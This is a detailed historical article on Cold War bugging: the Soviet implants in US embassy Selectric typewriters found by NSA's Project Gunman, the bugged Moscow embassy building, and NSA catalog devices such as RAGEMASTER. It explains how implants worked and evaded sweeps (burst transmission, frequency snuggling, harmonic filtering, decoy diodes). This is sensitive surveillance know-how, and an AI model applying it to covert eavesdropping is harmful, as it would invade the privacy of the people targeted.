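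NSA already had a low opinion of the Moscow embassy's security. According to another NSA history, a team the agency sent there in 1982 found alarms that didn't sound and cipher locks that didn't work. Walter Deeley, who ran NSA's communications-security branch, now proposed to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall and examine the old equipment in the United States.

NSA hid the plan from most of the government. Its relations with the State Department were poor after years of critical reports about embassy security, and NSA's director thought the CIA would mishandle the job. Secrecy was also a safety measure, because the Soviets had poisoned or otherwise injured foreign technicians who looked for bugs in their own countries' embassies. President Ronald Reagan approved the operation, Project Gunman, in February 1984. The White House at first allowed NSA to brief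 only the secretary of state and the CIA's director. It added Lawrence Eagleburger, whose 1976 fact sheet had told embassy staff about the Moscow Signal, only after much pleading.

### Ten tons in, eleven tons out

Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace the embassy's teleprinters, printers, computers, cipher machines and copiers. The embassy had no central inventory, and NSA could not openly send people to make one, so its communications staff quietly collected the details on a visit. About 60 percent of the replacements came from NSA and other government sources, and NSA bought the rest.

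Typewriters were an afterthought in the exchange. The embassy used about 250 IBM Selectrics, but IBM's factory in Kentucky could spare only 50 that suited the Soviet power supply. NSA took all 50 and assigned them to the most sensitive offices. The official in charge of the exchange later said he would have sent the shipment without them if they had arrived late. The searchers found implants only in typewriters, so if the shipment had gone without them, the searchers could have examined tons of equipment and concluded that the embassy was clean.

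NSA protected the new equipment against tampering in transit. Technicians X-rayed each item and took it apart to record its interior. They coated some components with a material that would reveal tampering and sealed the equipment in plastic bags they believed nobody in the Soviet Union could copy. The staples in the burlap wrapping had microscopic marks, and light sensors in the trailers recorded when anyone opened a door.

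The shipment left for Frankfurt on a military aircraft in May 1984, and Lufthansa flew it on to Moscow in stages. Large deliveries were normal in spring because the embassy's outside hoist froze every winter. Ambassador Arthur Hartman, who learned of the operation from a handwritten note, told his staff that they were getting better communications equipment. NSA's other cover story was that the old equipment was going back to the United States for a workplace-safety inspection.

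After the first day, the Soviets cut the power to the embassy's elevator, supposedly for maintenance. The team had to carry most of the equipment by hand, through halls 36 inches (91 cm) wide. They brought in about ten tons and took out eleven. The extra ton may have been bags of sensitive trash that NSA wanted to examine.

About 25 people searched the equipment at Fort Meade, starting with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find a bug. They found nothing for two months. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found the first bug.

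On the evening of Monday 23 July, a technician named Michael Arneson was working alone on the typewriters when an X-ray showed an extra coil on a Selectric's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a mass of circuits near the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued about whether the circuits were a normal part of the machine, since some newer typewriters had electronic memory. They concluded that a normal typewriter would not have so many circuits inside a metal support bar.

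By Maneki's count, six of the 44 typewriters that came back from Moscow contained implants. NSA taught inspectors from other agencies what to look for, and searchers then found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in Leningrad. The other NSA history reports ten bugged typewriters in the first shipment but the same total of sixteen.

### From a keystroke to a radio burst

Most typewriters of the time had a separate metal arm for each letter. The Selectric had a single ball with all the characters on its surface, which tilted and turned to bring the right one to the paper. Twelve of the sixteen bugged typewriters were Selectric IIs, whose ball carried 88 characters in four rows of 22. The shift key turned the ball halfway round to switch between lower and upper case, so each case used 4 × 11 = 44 positions.

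Six small bars inside the machine set the ball's position. Pressing a key pushed some of them forward and left the others where they were. Two of the bars controlled the tilt and four the rotation. If we write 1 for a bar that moves and 0 for one that stays, the settings that Crypto Museum lists follow two rules:

tilt = 3 − t₁ − 2t₂

rotation = 5 − r₁ − 2r₂ − 2r₃ − 5r₄

Tilt runs from 0 to 3 and selects the row. Rotation runs from −5 to +5 and selects one of eleven positions in that row. For example, a key that moves t₁, r₁ and r₂ gives a tilt of 2 and a rotation of 2. Anyone who knows which of the six bars moved can work out which key the typist pressed, but not whether Shift was held down.

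The implant used this as follows:

1. The Soviets replaced the six bars with copies made of metal that does not magnetize, and put a strong magnet in the tip of each.
2. They replaced an aluminium support bar near the tips with a hollow copy, which hid the electronics. Inside it were six magnetic sensors, one for each tip. The magnets' fields passed through the aluminium, so the sensors could detect the movement without touching anything.
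3. The electronics turned the pattern of movements into a four-bit code, meaning a group of four ones and zeros.
4. A small magnetic memory stored the codes for up to eight characters.
5. When the memory was full, a transmitter in the bar sent all eight in a short burst at about 30, 60 or 90 MHz. Some versions used the typewriter's own metal linkage as an antenna.

The magnets gave a strong, predictable signal over a very short distance. A small magnet's field weakens with roughly the cube of distance. If each tip passed 3 mm from its own sensor and 9 mm from the next, the second sensor would receive about 1/27 of the field that the first did, so the electronics could easily identify which bar had moved.

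A typist working at 60 words a minute strikes about five keys a second. The implant did not record spaces, so its memory, which held eight four-bit codes, would have filled about every two seconds. NSA has not published the transmission speed, but at 10,000 bits a second, for example, sending those 32 bits would have taken 3.2 milliseconds. The transmitter would then have been silent more than 99 percent of the time, even during fast typing.

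NSA's other history instead describes the sensors as picking up tiny fluctuations in current as the ball turned, which would be much closer to exploiting natural leakage. Maneki's version is more convincing because she used the reports of the engineers who took the implants apart, and all sixteen typewriters contained the replacement bars with magnets.

### Sixteen codes for 44 positions

Six bars can form 64 patterns, more than enough for 44 positions, but four bits can form only 16. If each code stood for two positions, the codes would cover only 32, so at least one had to stand for three or more. The implant also did not record the shift key, so each position could mean either of two characters.

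NSA's analysts concluded that the Soviets probably used the laws of probability to recover the text. Crypto Museum's educated guess is that the coding could have given each of the nine most common letters its own code, split the other 17 letters among six codes, and used the last code for punctuation.

Under this scheme, the Soviets would have received the nine most common letters in English (E, T, A, O, I, N, S, H and R) without ambiguity. These make up about 70 percent of ordinary text, and the Soviets could have worked out most of the other letters from context. For example, if M, P and V shared one code, B, G and W another, and F, K and Y a third, the M, B and Y in "embassy" would each have three possible readings. Of the 27 resulting combinations, only "embassy" is an English word.

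The frequency of letter pairs can also help when a whole word is unclear. If C and U share a code, a T followed by that code could mean TC or TU, but TU is far more common in English. A computer could score every possible reading of a passage by multiplying the probabilities of each letter given the one before it, then choose the reading with the highest score.

Letter statistics are far less helpful with numbers, because almost any digit can follow any other. If several digits shared a code, a reader might still recover a date from the surrounding words, but probably not a telephone number or a sum of money. The implant also did not record spaces, tabs or backspaces, and it missed the hyphen because typing one moved none of the six bars. A corrected word would have arrived with both the mistake and the correction in it.

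Crypto Museum also considers whether the designers had only four-bit electronics and spread each six-bit pattern over more than one code. That would have preserved all the information from the bars. This idea is hard to reconcile with NSA's description, in which each stored character took four bits and the missing keys added to an existing ambiguity. NSA called the code a "frequency select word". Crypto Museum takes this to refer to letter frequency, but it might instead mean that each code selected one of sixteen radio frequencies.

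### Five generations and a half-hour installation

The NSA identified five generations of the implant. Three ran on eight, nine or ten batteries. The other two drew power from the mains and signalled whether the typewriter was on. The table combines Maneki's delivery dates with Crypto Museum's numbers for Leningrad.

| Shipped or delivered | Place | Implants | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Batteries |
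| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Batteries |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Batteries |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains, improved |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Batteries, improved |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains, improved |

The later battery versions had a test point under a screw at the end of the bar, where a probe could check the voltage without anyone opening the implant. The test point might have been for a last check before delivery, or for someone who could reach the typewriter in the office. Some of the batteries were dated 1979, although most of the battery-powered machines had arrived by 1977. Somebody might have replaced the original batteries, or the ones dated 1979 might have come from the 1982 Leningrad machine.

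NSA's engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour, because the work was mainly swapping finished parts. The FBI concluded that Soviet intelligence had most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs held the typewriters. NSA's other history mentions Poland as another possible place. Either way, this was interdiction, the practice of intercepting equipment in transit, altering it and sending it on to the buyer. The investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

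State Department rules required equipment for classified work to travel with couriers, but a few typewriters went through ordinary channels with office furniture. Some of these typewriters had TEMPEST modifications to reduce their emanations. According to the NSA history, the modifications made it easy for the KGB to pick out the machines likely to handle secrets. They also gave no protection against the implant, which had its own transmitter.

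Implanted typewriters seem to have reached the embassy's most sensitive offices more often than chance would predict, although a State Department engineer told The Foreign Service Journal that the Soviets could not control where the machines ended up. The 44 typewriters that NSA brought home came from those offices, and 14 percent of them contained implants. If the embassy had about 250 typewriters in all, only about 3 percent of the others did. The difference is consistent with the KGB choosing machines with TEMPEST modifications, but with only thirteen implants in the embassy, some of it may be due to chance.

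### How the implants got past the sweeps

Many of the American sweep teams' instruments dated from the 1950s. Their spectrum analyzers, which show how much radio energy is present at each frequency, were too slow to register such short bursts. Newer models could add up the energy over time, but they would have detected the bursts only if someone happened to be typing while the implant was on and the analyzer was covering the right frequencies.

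The Soviets could also switch the implants off remotely when a sweep team arrived. In 1952, Joseph Bezjian found the Great Seal bug by posing as a house guest so the Soviets would keep their beam on. Detecting a typewriter implant by radio would have required a similar trick, with somebody typing as usual while the team listened.

Even a team that listened at the right moment could have missed the signal. The Soviets set the implants to transmit in the same frequency bands as their own television stations, a technique known as snuggling. On an analyzer's screen, a weak burst close to a strong broadcast looks like part of the broadcast.

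Switching off an implant does not hide it from a nonlinear junction detector, which sends out a radio signal and looks for its harmonics, meaning signals at multiples of the original frequency. A semiconductor produces harmonics because the current through it is not simply proportional to the voltage. We can approximate the current as

i = av + bv²

where a and b are constants. If the detector's signal produces a voltage v = V cos(2πft), the squared term becomes

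bv² = (bV²/2)(1 + cos(4πft))

The last part varies at 2f, twice the frequency the detector sent. Ordinary metal produces little or no signal at 2f, so a strong signal there usually means hidden electronics. The Soviets built filters into the implant to suppress these harmonics. Maneki takes this as a sign that the Soviets knew how American teams worked.

The last protection was the bar itself, which looked like a single piece of metal. Crypto Museum writes that even a trained IBM service engineer could not have distinguished it from the original. In practice, searchers needed X-rays to find the implants. Polaroid made only about 3,000 sheets of the necessary film a year, and NSA had used 10,000 by the time of the discovery. One analyst had been discouraging colleagues from taking so many X-rays.

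### The chimney antenna of 1978

American technicians had found part of the system six years earlier, in May 1978, when they discovered an antenna in a chimney in the embassy's south wing. Jack Matlock, then in charge of the embassy, reported the details to Washington in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (Matlock, 1978). He described a modified three-element Yagi, a directional antenna of the kind used for television. It hung near the top of the seventh floor and fed a box that was probably an amplifier. Cables ran down the shaft and into the Soviet apartment building next door.

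At the bottom, the technicians found a tunnel with more cables and several trip wires, which led to a plastic bag. Matlock asked for permission to retrieve equipment from the Soviet end that night. His technicians planned to pull the bag out with a rope after everyone had left the tunnel, in case the wires set off explosives or gas. Washington had ordered the embassy not to break through any barriers because it thought the risk outweighed the likely gain, according to *Telegram From the Department of State*.

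Vance (1978), then the US secretary of state, recorded in *Telegram From the Department of State* that he had protested in person to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 26 May, and that Gromyko said he knew nothing about it. On 21 June the embassy staff heard what sounded like a jackhammer behind the wall at the base of the shaft. They broke into a nearby ventilation duct and found a second opening from the apartment building, about 18 inches (46 cm) square. Matlock reported that the noise stopped once the Soviets realized the Americans had noticed. The Soviet agency that looked after foreign embassies then demanded that the Americans restore the chimney to its original condition.

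The antenna was sized for 60 and 90 MHz, two of the three frequency bands that the implants used. Half a wavelength at those frequencies is 2.5 and 1.7 metres. The antenna was vertically polarized, so its rods stood upright and could fit in a chimney. In 1978 American intelligence did not know what was transmitting to the antenna or what it was for. CBS News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985) reported that officials made the connection only after the typewriter implants were discovered.

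The transmitters could be very weak because there was an antenna inside the building. An ordinary typewriter part radiates poorly at these frequencies because it is much shorter than half a wavelength, and the machine's heavy aluminium frame would have weakened the signal further. Crypto Museum suggests that the battery-powered implants relied on the chimney antenna, while the later mains-powered ones could reach a listening post outside. A control zone around the embassy would have been no use against collection through the chimney antenna.

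A technician checked the embassy's typewriters in 1978. He assumed that any bug would draw power from the mains, so he X-rayed only the motor, the power switch and the start capacitor. Maneki says he found nothing because the implants of that time ran on batteries. But according to her delivery dates, a typewriter with a mains-powered implant had gone to Moscow in November 1977. He may not have examined that typewriter, or the switch in the first mains-powered version may have looked ordinary.

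No known implant reached Moscow between November 1977 and February 1982. Losing the antenna may have forced the Soviets to stop until they had a version that worked without it. Or they may have kept bugging typewriters, and the embassy had discarded those machines by 1984.

The State Department missed another clue in the Soviets' treatment of their own typewriters. The Soviets barred their staff from typing classified documents on electric machines. They sent their embassies manual typewriters for this work in diplomatic pouches and stored the machines in sealed containers when they were not in use.

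### What the Soviets read

Maneki judged that the sixteen typewriters were a valuable source for the Soviets, but nobody could measure the damage. The FBI tried to find out when each machine had arrived, which rooms it had been in and who had used it. Investigators could not reconstruct this history because the embassy and the consulate routinely destroyed their records every two years, and staff usually moved on after about two years.

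The NSA history places some of the bugged typewriters in the offices of the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, its human rights officer and the consul general in Leningrad. Another, in the agricultural attaché's office, produced some of the best information, but NSA has redacted the reasons. These are probably the places where searchers found the machines in 1984, so the machines may have been elsewhere earlier.

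The usual description of the operation as lasting eight years can exaggerate how much the Soviets collected. Only one of the known implants could have been in place for nearly that long, and nine of the thirteen in Moscow arrived in 1982 or later. If all sixteen had worked from delivery until July 1984, they would have provided about 60 typewriter-years of text, an average of less than four years per machine. The real figure for these sixteen must be lower, since batteries run down and the Soviets sometimes switched the implants off. But the Soviets may also have bugged other typewriters that the embassy got rid of before anyone checked them.

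The implants captured documents before anyone encrypted them, but not handwritten notes, conversations or anything typed on another machine. A State Department team completed its own damage assessment in July 1985. The earlier, classified version of Maneki's history cites that assessment, but the government removed much of her discussion of the damage before releasing that version.

### Changes in shipping and inspection

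NSA kept the discovery secret at first. It briefed its senior officials one at a time in a soundproof test chamber, and later warned other agencies and allied governments. CBS broke the story on 25 March 1985 but got some details wrong. William Casey, the CIA's director, demanded a list of everyone NSA had briefed, but the list was so long that he gave up looking for the source of the leak.

The publicity forced the State Department to act. In November 1985 it established the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, under an assistant secretary of state, to protect its buildings, staff and information. In 1988 it built a facility to inspect and package all equipment that processed plaintext before shipping it overseas, which addressed the weakness the KGB had probably exploited. The facility was still running when Maneki wrote the classified version of her history, about two decades later.

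Congress provided $35 million in 1986 to improve embassy security, but the agencies cooperated poorly and carried out only some of the recommendations they received. NSA proposed a joint center with 76 staff and a budget of just over $28 million a year, but the State Department opposed the plan and eventually defeated it. The main accounts of these disputes come from NSA, which emerged with a better reputation than the State Department. In the classified version of one account, Maneki accused the State Department of a "lax attitude" to embassy security, while the public version says the department gave security a lower priority than NSA did.

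The discovery drew NSA's attention to ordinary office equipment. Its security staff had concentrated on cipher machines, which the Soviets had bypassed by bugging typewriters. In 1985 the agency renamed its communications-security branch Information Security, partly to reflect this wider responsibility. In 1986 it set up a center to work on detecting bugs and securing equipment during manufacture.

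The NSA also expanded its work on tamper detection, which a CIA expert had helped it start in the late 1970s. Its technicians developed holographic and prism labels that an intruder could not easily replace after removing them. In 1989 the agency put all this work into a single division, with a branch to train the products' users.

A visit to the USS *Mount Whitney* in spring 1984 had shown the need for training. An NSA chemist asked the man responsible for the ship's cipher keys where he kept them. He showed her the plastic bags that had held the tamper-proof canister and told her they were excellent for storing fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of the canister at once, instead of only the one he needed that day, so it no longer protected any of them.

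Matlock also changed his habits. As the embassy's second-ranking diplomat in the 1970s, he used to say that if the Soviets wanted his opinion, they were welcome to it, according to Macmillan's *Our Spies Are Dying*, an excerpt from Haseltine's book about Charles Gandy. By the late 1980s, when he was ambassador, he refused to write messages on an electric typewriter and drafted them in longhand instead.

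## The bugged structure of the new US embassy building in Moscow

The KGB had to intercept the embassy's typewriters in transit to bug them, but it could bug the new embassy office building in Moscow during construction, because the United States had agreed to let Soviet contractors make and erect the frame. Construction began in 1979. When the Americans stopped it in August 1985, the walls, floors and roof were in place and contained listening equipment. Diplomats could not move in until May 2000, after American workers had replaced the top floors.

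### How Soviet contractors came to supply the frame

The two governments agreed in 1969 to exchange sites for new embassies, and in December 1972 they signed the conditions of construction. According to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the host country would lay the foundation and build the structure with its own materials. Its workers would also install most of the other systems, under the owner's supervision and with materials the owner chose. Only the interior finishing of the top four of the eight floors was left entirely to the owner. The Americans planned to do their most sensitive work near the top of the building, where they controlled the surfaces of the rooms but not the columns and floors around them.

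In *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, examined why the State Department had accepted Soviet labor and materials. The department's internal documents gave three reasons. If Americans built the embassy in Moscow, the Soviets could bring their own workers to Washington, and some might be spies. Soviet workers might also be cheaper, and the Soviets had built every other foreign embassy in Moscow.

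The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) found that the Soviets had made all the precast concrete parts for the American building off site, without American supervision. When builders pour concrete on site, an inspector can first look at the steel reinforcing bars in the mold, but the inside of a precast column is already hidden when it arrives. At their own new embassy in Washington, the Soviets used only concrete poured on site. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial *The Great Gaffe* (October 1988) blamed the White House for accepting a Soviet offer of prefabricated modules.

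The committee also found that American blueprints identified nearly every office by name, while the Soviet plans for Washington were marked with little more than "office area". In Washington, the Soviets had about 30 people watching 100 American workers, or one for every three or four. In Moscow, the Americans had 20 to 30 Seabees (Navy construction troops) watching 600 to 800 Soviet workers, or one for every 20 to 40. The Americans also installed sensors and cameras around the Moscow site, but a series of "mishaps" soon disabled them.

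### Six years of warnings

US officials expected the KGB to bug the building. Robert Lamb, the assistant secretary of state for diplomatic security, told Congress in 1987 that they had known this from the start and had a strategy for finding the devices, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. The intelligence agencies thought they could neutralize whatever they found.

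In 1980, about six months after work on the foundation began, KGB defector Victor Sheymov urged the Americans to stop. According to Hyde's summary of Sheymov's account, the KGB planned to embed devices in the concrete and steel beams and to tunnel to the foundation. The building's design would let it send microphones and cameras from there up to the top floor at any time. Later it would add more devices in furniture and equipment.

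The first independent confirmation came in 1982, but Soviet workers stayed on the site for another three years. Some officials blamed the State Department for ignoring the warnings to avoid a diplomatic row and further delay. Others blamed the intelligence agencies for believing they could find every bug. Hyde thought both were probably at fault.

On 17 August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete, the Americans locked the Soviet workers out without warning. Inspection teams then worked around the clock, often without light or heat. They worked in silence because they assumed that some of the bugs were active.

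### What was in the concrete

The State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* lists the main findings that led to the lockout. Someone had altered reinforcing bars in the concrete pillars to serve as antennas. The Soviets had changed the roof design without permission, and the Americans had caught workers putting objects into the concrete. The department concluded that these changes formed the foundations of an extensive bugging network.

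A reinforcing bar can work as a half-wave antenna. Concrete slows radio waves, so a bar of length L buried deep in it resonates at roughly

f = c / (2L√ε)

where c is the speed of light and ε is the concrete's relative permittivity, a measure of how much it slows the wave. With ε at about 6, a bar 3 metres long, roughly the height of a storey, would resonate near 20 MHz. Bars in an ordinary column touch one another and are tied together with wire, which spoils this. A builder could make a better antenna by insulating one bar from the rest and attaching a cable to it. The history does not say how the Soviets had altered the bars.

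The newspaper article *Soviets' elaborate bug network makes embassy 'listening device'* (Gertz, 1987) adds much more detail from unnamed officials. They described microphones throughout the floor planks, devices wired inside bricks, and coaxial cables in the prefabricated columns. About 500 metal frames that held bricks to the outside of the building formed an electrically connected network. Investigators got their first hard evidence in late 1986, when they removed several bugs from columns and floor planks.

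The article is not reliable on every detail. It dates the removal of the Soviet workers to August 1982, three years too early, and says the typewriter implants picked up the noise of characters striking the paper, when they sensed magnets. But official sources support its main point. Hyde confirmed in a second statement that many of the devices were inside structural parts, even on the lower five floors, where the Americans planned less sensitive work.

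Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that inspectors also found a power source shaped like a bow tie inside a wall and called it "batwing". Antennas that receive a wide range of frequencies are often shaped like bow ties, so the device might have drawn its power from a radio beam, as the CIA's EASYCHAIR bugs did. No public account explains how it worked.

### What the Soviets meant it to do

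Some of the equipment was clearly for listening to conversations. One of Gertz's officials said the building was also designed to attack "electronic emanations, like typewriters". The officials also described sound-sensitive steel beams that could pick up slight vibrations from code machines. If they were right, the frame would have collected compromising emanations by both radio and sound. It was well placed to do both, because an antenna in a column could be within a few metres of a machine and inside any guarded zone around the building.

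Arthur Hartman, the US ambassador until 1987, mentioned another theory in an oral history from ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections. He had heard that the whole building was supposed to resonate under microwaves, so that the Soviets could pick up conversations from the reflected beam. This would be very difficult with plain concrete. Ordinary speech moves the air back and forth by roughly 15 nanometres, and a heavy column moves far less. Even if a column moved the full 15 nanometres, the phase of a reflected beam with a wavelength of 3 cm would shift by only

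Δφ = 4πx / λ = 4π × 15 × 10⁻⁹ / 0.03 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ radians

or less than a thousandth of a degree. The theory is more plausible if the beam was meant to strike devices in the frame that responded to sound much more strongly, as the membrane in the Great Seal did.

James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and CIA director who led one of the official reviews, reported in 1987 that the Americans understood neither the technology nor the strategy behind the bugging system. One likely reason is that the system was unfinished. Sheymov had described later rounds of installation, and a cable that seemed to lead nowhere might have been meant for a device that the lockout kept the Soviets from adding. The Senate committee said the details remained classified. It is unclear whether the whole system would have worked, because the Soviets never tested it in an occupied embassy.

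### Why a search could not clear the building

The searchers in Moscow had to examine an eight-storey building where it stood, whereas NSA could fly the embassy's typewriters home to X-ray them and take them apart. Engineers use gamma rays from cobalt-60 to photograph the inside of thick concrete, but about 6 cm of concrete blocks half of them. Only about 1 percent would pass through a 40 cm column, and the reinforcing bars would cast shadows on the picture.

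The Soviets made the search harder with decoys. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, workers had thrown wrenches, pipes and loose diodes into the concrete. Metal detectors react to the wrenches and pipes, and a nonlinear junction detector gets the same harmonics from a loose diode as from one in a working bug. If a floor contained 1,000 diodes and only 10 belonged to bugs, searchers who couldn't tell them apart would drill an average of about 100 holes for each bug they found.

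They could not drill freely because some of the devices were in load-bearing parts of the building. Hyde wrote that engineers had begun to worry about the structure after earlier removals and that further work had become too slow and expensive.

Even a very thorough search leaves doubt. If a building contains n bugs and searchers have a probability p of finding each one, the chance that they find them all is

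P = pⁿ

With 100 bugs and a 99 percent chance of finding each, P, the chance of finding them all, is only about 37 percent. The formula unrealistically assumes that finding one bug is independent of finding another. A method that detects one bug will usually detect others of the same design, but may completely miss a design the searchers haven't thought of. Sheymov said the KGB planned several overlapping systems, and Hyde suggested that it might even want searchers to find a few bugs so they would think they had found them all.

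A supplier that controls the factory therefore has a lasting advantage. It knows what it put in each part and can design the part around a hidden device, while the buyer has to search everything without knowing what to look for. The same problem could arise with precast parts for an AI data center. The buyer can avoid much of this problem by watching production and guarding the parts until they are installed. In 1987 the State Department began to require secure transport for all materials and furnishings used in new construction and security upgrades at overseas posts.

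### Demolish it, clean it or build on top

The State Department originally estimated that the whole complex, including apartments and recreational buildings, would cost $75 million to $100 million, according to *Overseas Construction* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. By March 1987, Congress had appropriated $192 million and the department had spent about $137 million, including about $23 million on the office building. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) attributes the increase to inflation, added requirements, security changes and delays by the Soviet contractor.

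The Senate committee recommended in April 1987 that the United States demolish the office building. The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* reported that the vote was 15 to 0 and that experts expected to need two to five years just to learn whether they could neutralize the bugs. After a Marine guard confessed to helping the KGB, President Reagan also ordered reviews of the old and new embassies. Schlesinger recommended replacing the top three floors and adding an annex. The president's intelligence advisory board also favored partial rebuilding, but its plan cost more than twice as much. That September, the administration sounded out Congress on a third plan, described in the Los Angeles Times' *5 Floors of U.S. Embassy May Be Rebuilt*.

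| Date | Plan | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Schlesinger: replace the top three floors and add a six-storey annex | $35 million |
| 1987 | Advisory board: partly rebuild and remove the bugs | $80 million |
| September 1987 | Administration: rebuild the top five floors | $87 million |
| By October 1988 | Consultants: demolish and rebuild everything | $160 million |
| 1990 | State Department: demolish and rebuild on the old foundation | $270 million |
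| 1990 | Alternative: replace only the top three floors | $202 million |

The early cost estimates were probably far too low. Hyde called all the estimates unreliable, partly because nobody had done detailed studies. Security items made up most of the $270 million, and GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) warned that even this figure might be too low.

Reagan decided in October 1988 to demolish the building. The Bush administration reconsidered, then chose demolition in December 1989, but Congress refused to fund it for 1991. Some members thought demolition wasteful and preferred to finish the building for unclassified work. Hyde objected that bugs in ordinary offices would still reveal schedules, quarrels and personal weaknesses, which the KGB could use to recruit spies.

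### Bakatin's plans

In December 1991 Vadim Bakatin, the head of the KGB, gave the US ambassador, Robert Strauss, a file and a case of electronic devices. He said they were the plans for the bugging and the instruments used, and that he wanted nothing in return. He hoped the Americans could now finish the building. The KGB had denied its role for years, and Soviet hardliners accused Bakatin of treason.

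Strauss thought Bakatin was sincere, but replied that if he tried to use the building, people would believe the KGB had disclosed three-quarters of the bugs and kept back the rest. Hartman later said he did not know whether the plans revealed everything.

In principle, the Americans could have tested the plans against the bugs they had already found. If the KGB had left out a random quarter of its devices, the chance that the plans would still include all of, say, 20 known ones would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. A full match would be good evidence against random omissions, but a service that wanted to keep some bugs would list the ones it believed the Americans had found and leave out the others. Bakatin could also have handed over everything he had without knowing about devices that his own officers had concealed from him.

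### New floors on the old frame

A fire in the old embassy in March 1991 worsened the shortage of space, and the State Department returned to Schlesinger's idea of replacing only the upper floors. In June 1992, Russia agreed to let Americans do the work with American materials and an American design. Congress appropriated $240 million over two years but did not approve the detailed plan until October 1994.

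Contractors with top-secret clearances began taking the building down to the sixth-floor slab in January 1997. They then built four new floors and a penthouse, a project nicknamed "Top Hat". Armed American guards escorted the materials and furniture from Finland. The fifth floor became a transition to the secure area above, and the State Department planned to install shielding between the classified and unclassified floors.

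The Americans could therefore assume the lower floors were bugged instead of having to prove they were clean. They could keep classified work out of those floors and try to block signals from the floors above. Hyde's worry about unclassified conversations remained, and the shielding had to work against devices the Americans did not fully understand. The State Department cleared the building for use on 5 May 2000. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the total cost at more than $370 million. That is close to the sum of the $137 million spent by 1987 and the later $240 million, so it probably includes the apartments and other buildings in the complex.

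### The African Union headquarters

A more recent accusation concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, which China paid for, a Chinese state-owned company built, and which opened in 2012. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years, until technicians noticed in January 2017. The newspaper also reported that a later sweep had found microphones in desks and walls. Officials at the organization told the Financial Times the same thing about the data. China's ambassador to the African Union called the report absurd, and the head of the organization's commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, also denied it. Nobody has published the network records or shown the microphones, so the public evidence is much weaker than for Moscow, where American inspectors removed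 devices from the concrete and the head of the KGB handed over plans. The main allegation also concerns computers, which the African Union could replace without tearing down any floors.

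## Retro-reflectors and radio implants in the leaked NSA catalog

Eight years after American diplomats moved into the rebuilt Moscow embassy, NSA was offering its operators implants that worked on some of the same principles as the Soviet ones. The devices appear in *ANT Product Data* (2008), an internal NSA catalog. The German magazine Der Spiegel published it on 29 December 2013, and the leaker remains unknown. According to Crypto Museum's *NSA*, the ANT department supplied tools to Tailored Access Operations, NSA's hacking unit, and to other customers.

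The entries date from June 2008 to April 2009. They give each device's function and state of development, and usually its price, but not where anyone used it. Some describe retro-reflectors, which work on the same principle as the Great Seal bug. Others describe implants with their own radios, like the Soviet typewriter implants.

### From the beam to the picture

The most complete retro-reflector system in the catalog read computer screens. NSA called this kind of collection VAGRANT. It worked as follows:

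1. Someone put RAGEMASTER, a small implant, in the cable between a computer and its monitor. It usually sat inside the ferrite, the lump on a cable that suppresses interference.
2. An operator nearby switched on CTX4000, a portable radar, and aimed a steady beam at the cable at a frequency between 1 and 2 GHz.
3. RAGEMASTER tapped the wire that carried the brightness of the red part of each dot on the screen. As the voltage on this wire changed, the reflected beam changed with it.
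4. The radar picked up the reflection and extracted the red signal.
5. NIGHTWATCH, a PC in a shielded case, arranged the signal into lines and frames and displayed the picture. The operator could also send frames to NSA analysts in Washington.

A radar of this kind extracts the signal by multiplying the reflection by a copy of the beam. Suppose that the part of the reflection that carries data is m(t) cos(2πft + φ), where m(t) is the red signal, f the beam's frequency and φ a phase that depends on the distance to the implant. Then

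m(t) cos(2πft + φ) × cos(2πft) = ½ m(t) cos φ + ½ m(t) cos(4πft + φ)

A filter removes the last term, which varies at about twice the beam's frequency, and leaves ½ m(t) cos φ. If φ is 90 degrees, cos φ is 0 and the picture disappears. At 1.5 GHz the wavelength is 20 cm, so moving the radar 2.5 cm closer shortens the round trip by a quarter of a wavelength. That can reduce the signal from its maximum to zero. CTX4000 had a knob on its front panel for adjusting the phase. It also had two video outputs a quarter of a cycle apart, so that one would be strong when the other was weak.

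RAGEMASTER was made for analog VGA cables, whose red wire normally carries no signal marking the start of each line or frame, so the operator had to find the line and frame rates by other means. A common display of the time, with 1,024 by 768 pixels and 60 frames a second, drew about 48,000 lines a second (48 kHz). NIGHTWATCH could search for line rates up to 150 kHz.

Once the rates were right, NIGHTWATCH could average as many as 65,536 frames, improving the signal-to-noise ratio by about 48 decibels. Under the fourth-power rule for reflected beams, that extends the range sixteenfold. But averaging that many frames takes 18 minutes at 60 frames a second, and anything that changes on the screen during that time blurs. Averaging for one second gives about 18 decibels and nearly triples the range.

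The frames must also stay aligned. This display sent 65 million dots a second, counting the gaps between lines, so a clock error of one part in a million would shift the picture by 65 dots after one second. NIGHTWATCH had a card that kept accurate time and a function that locked onto the line rate.

The NSA found by experiment that the red wire gave the strongest return and the clearest picture. Black text on a white background shows up well because white contains full red and black contains none. Pure red text on white would be invisible because the red wire carries the same voltage for both.

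The NSA wrote that RAGEMASTER made the video signal easier to collect, which implies that operators could sometimes read an unmodified monitor or cable by illuminating it. The catalog doesn't specify how much the implant helped, and it gives no range for collection with or without it.

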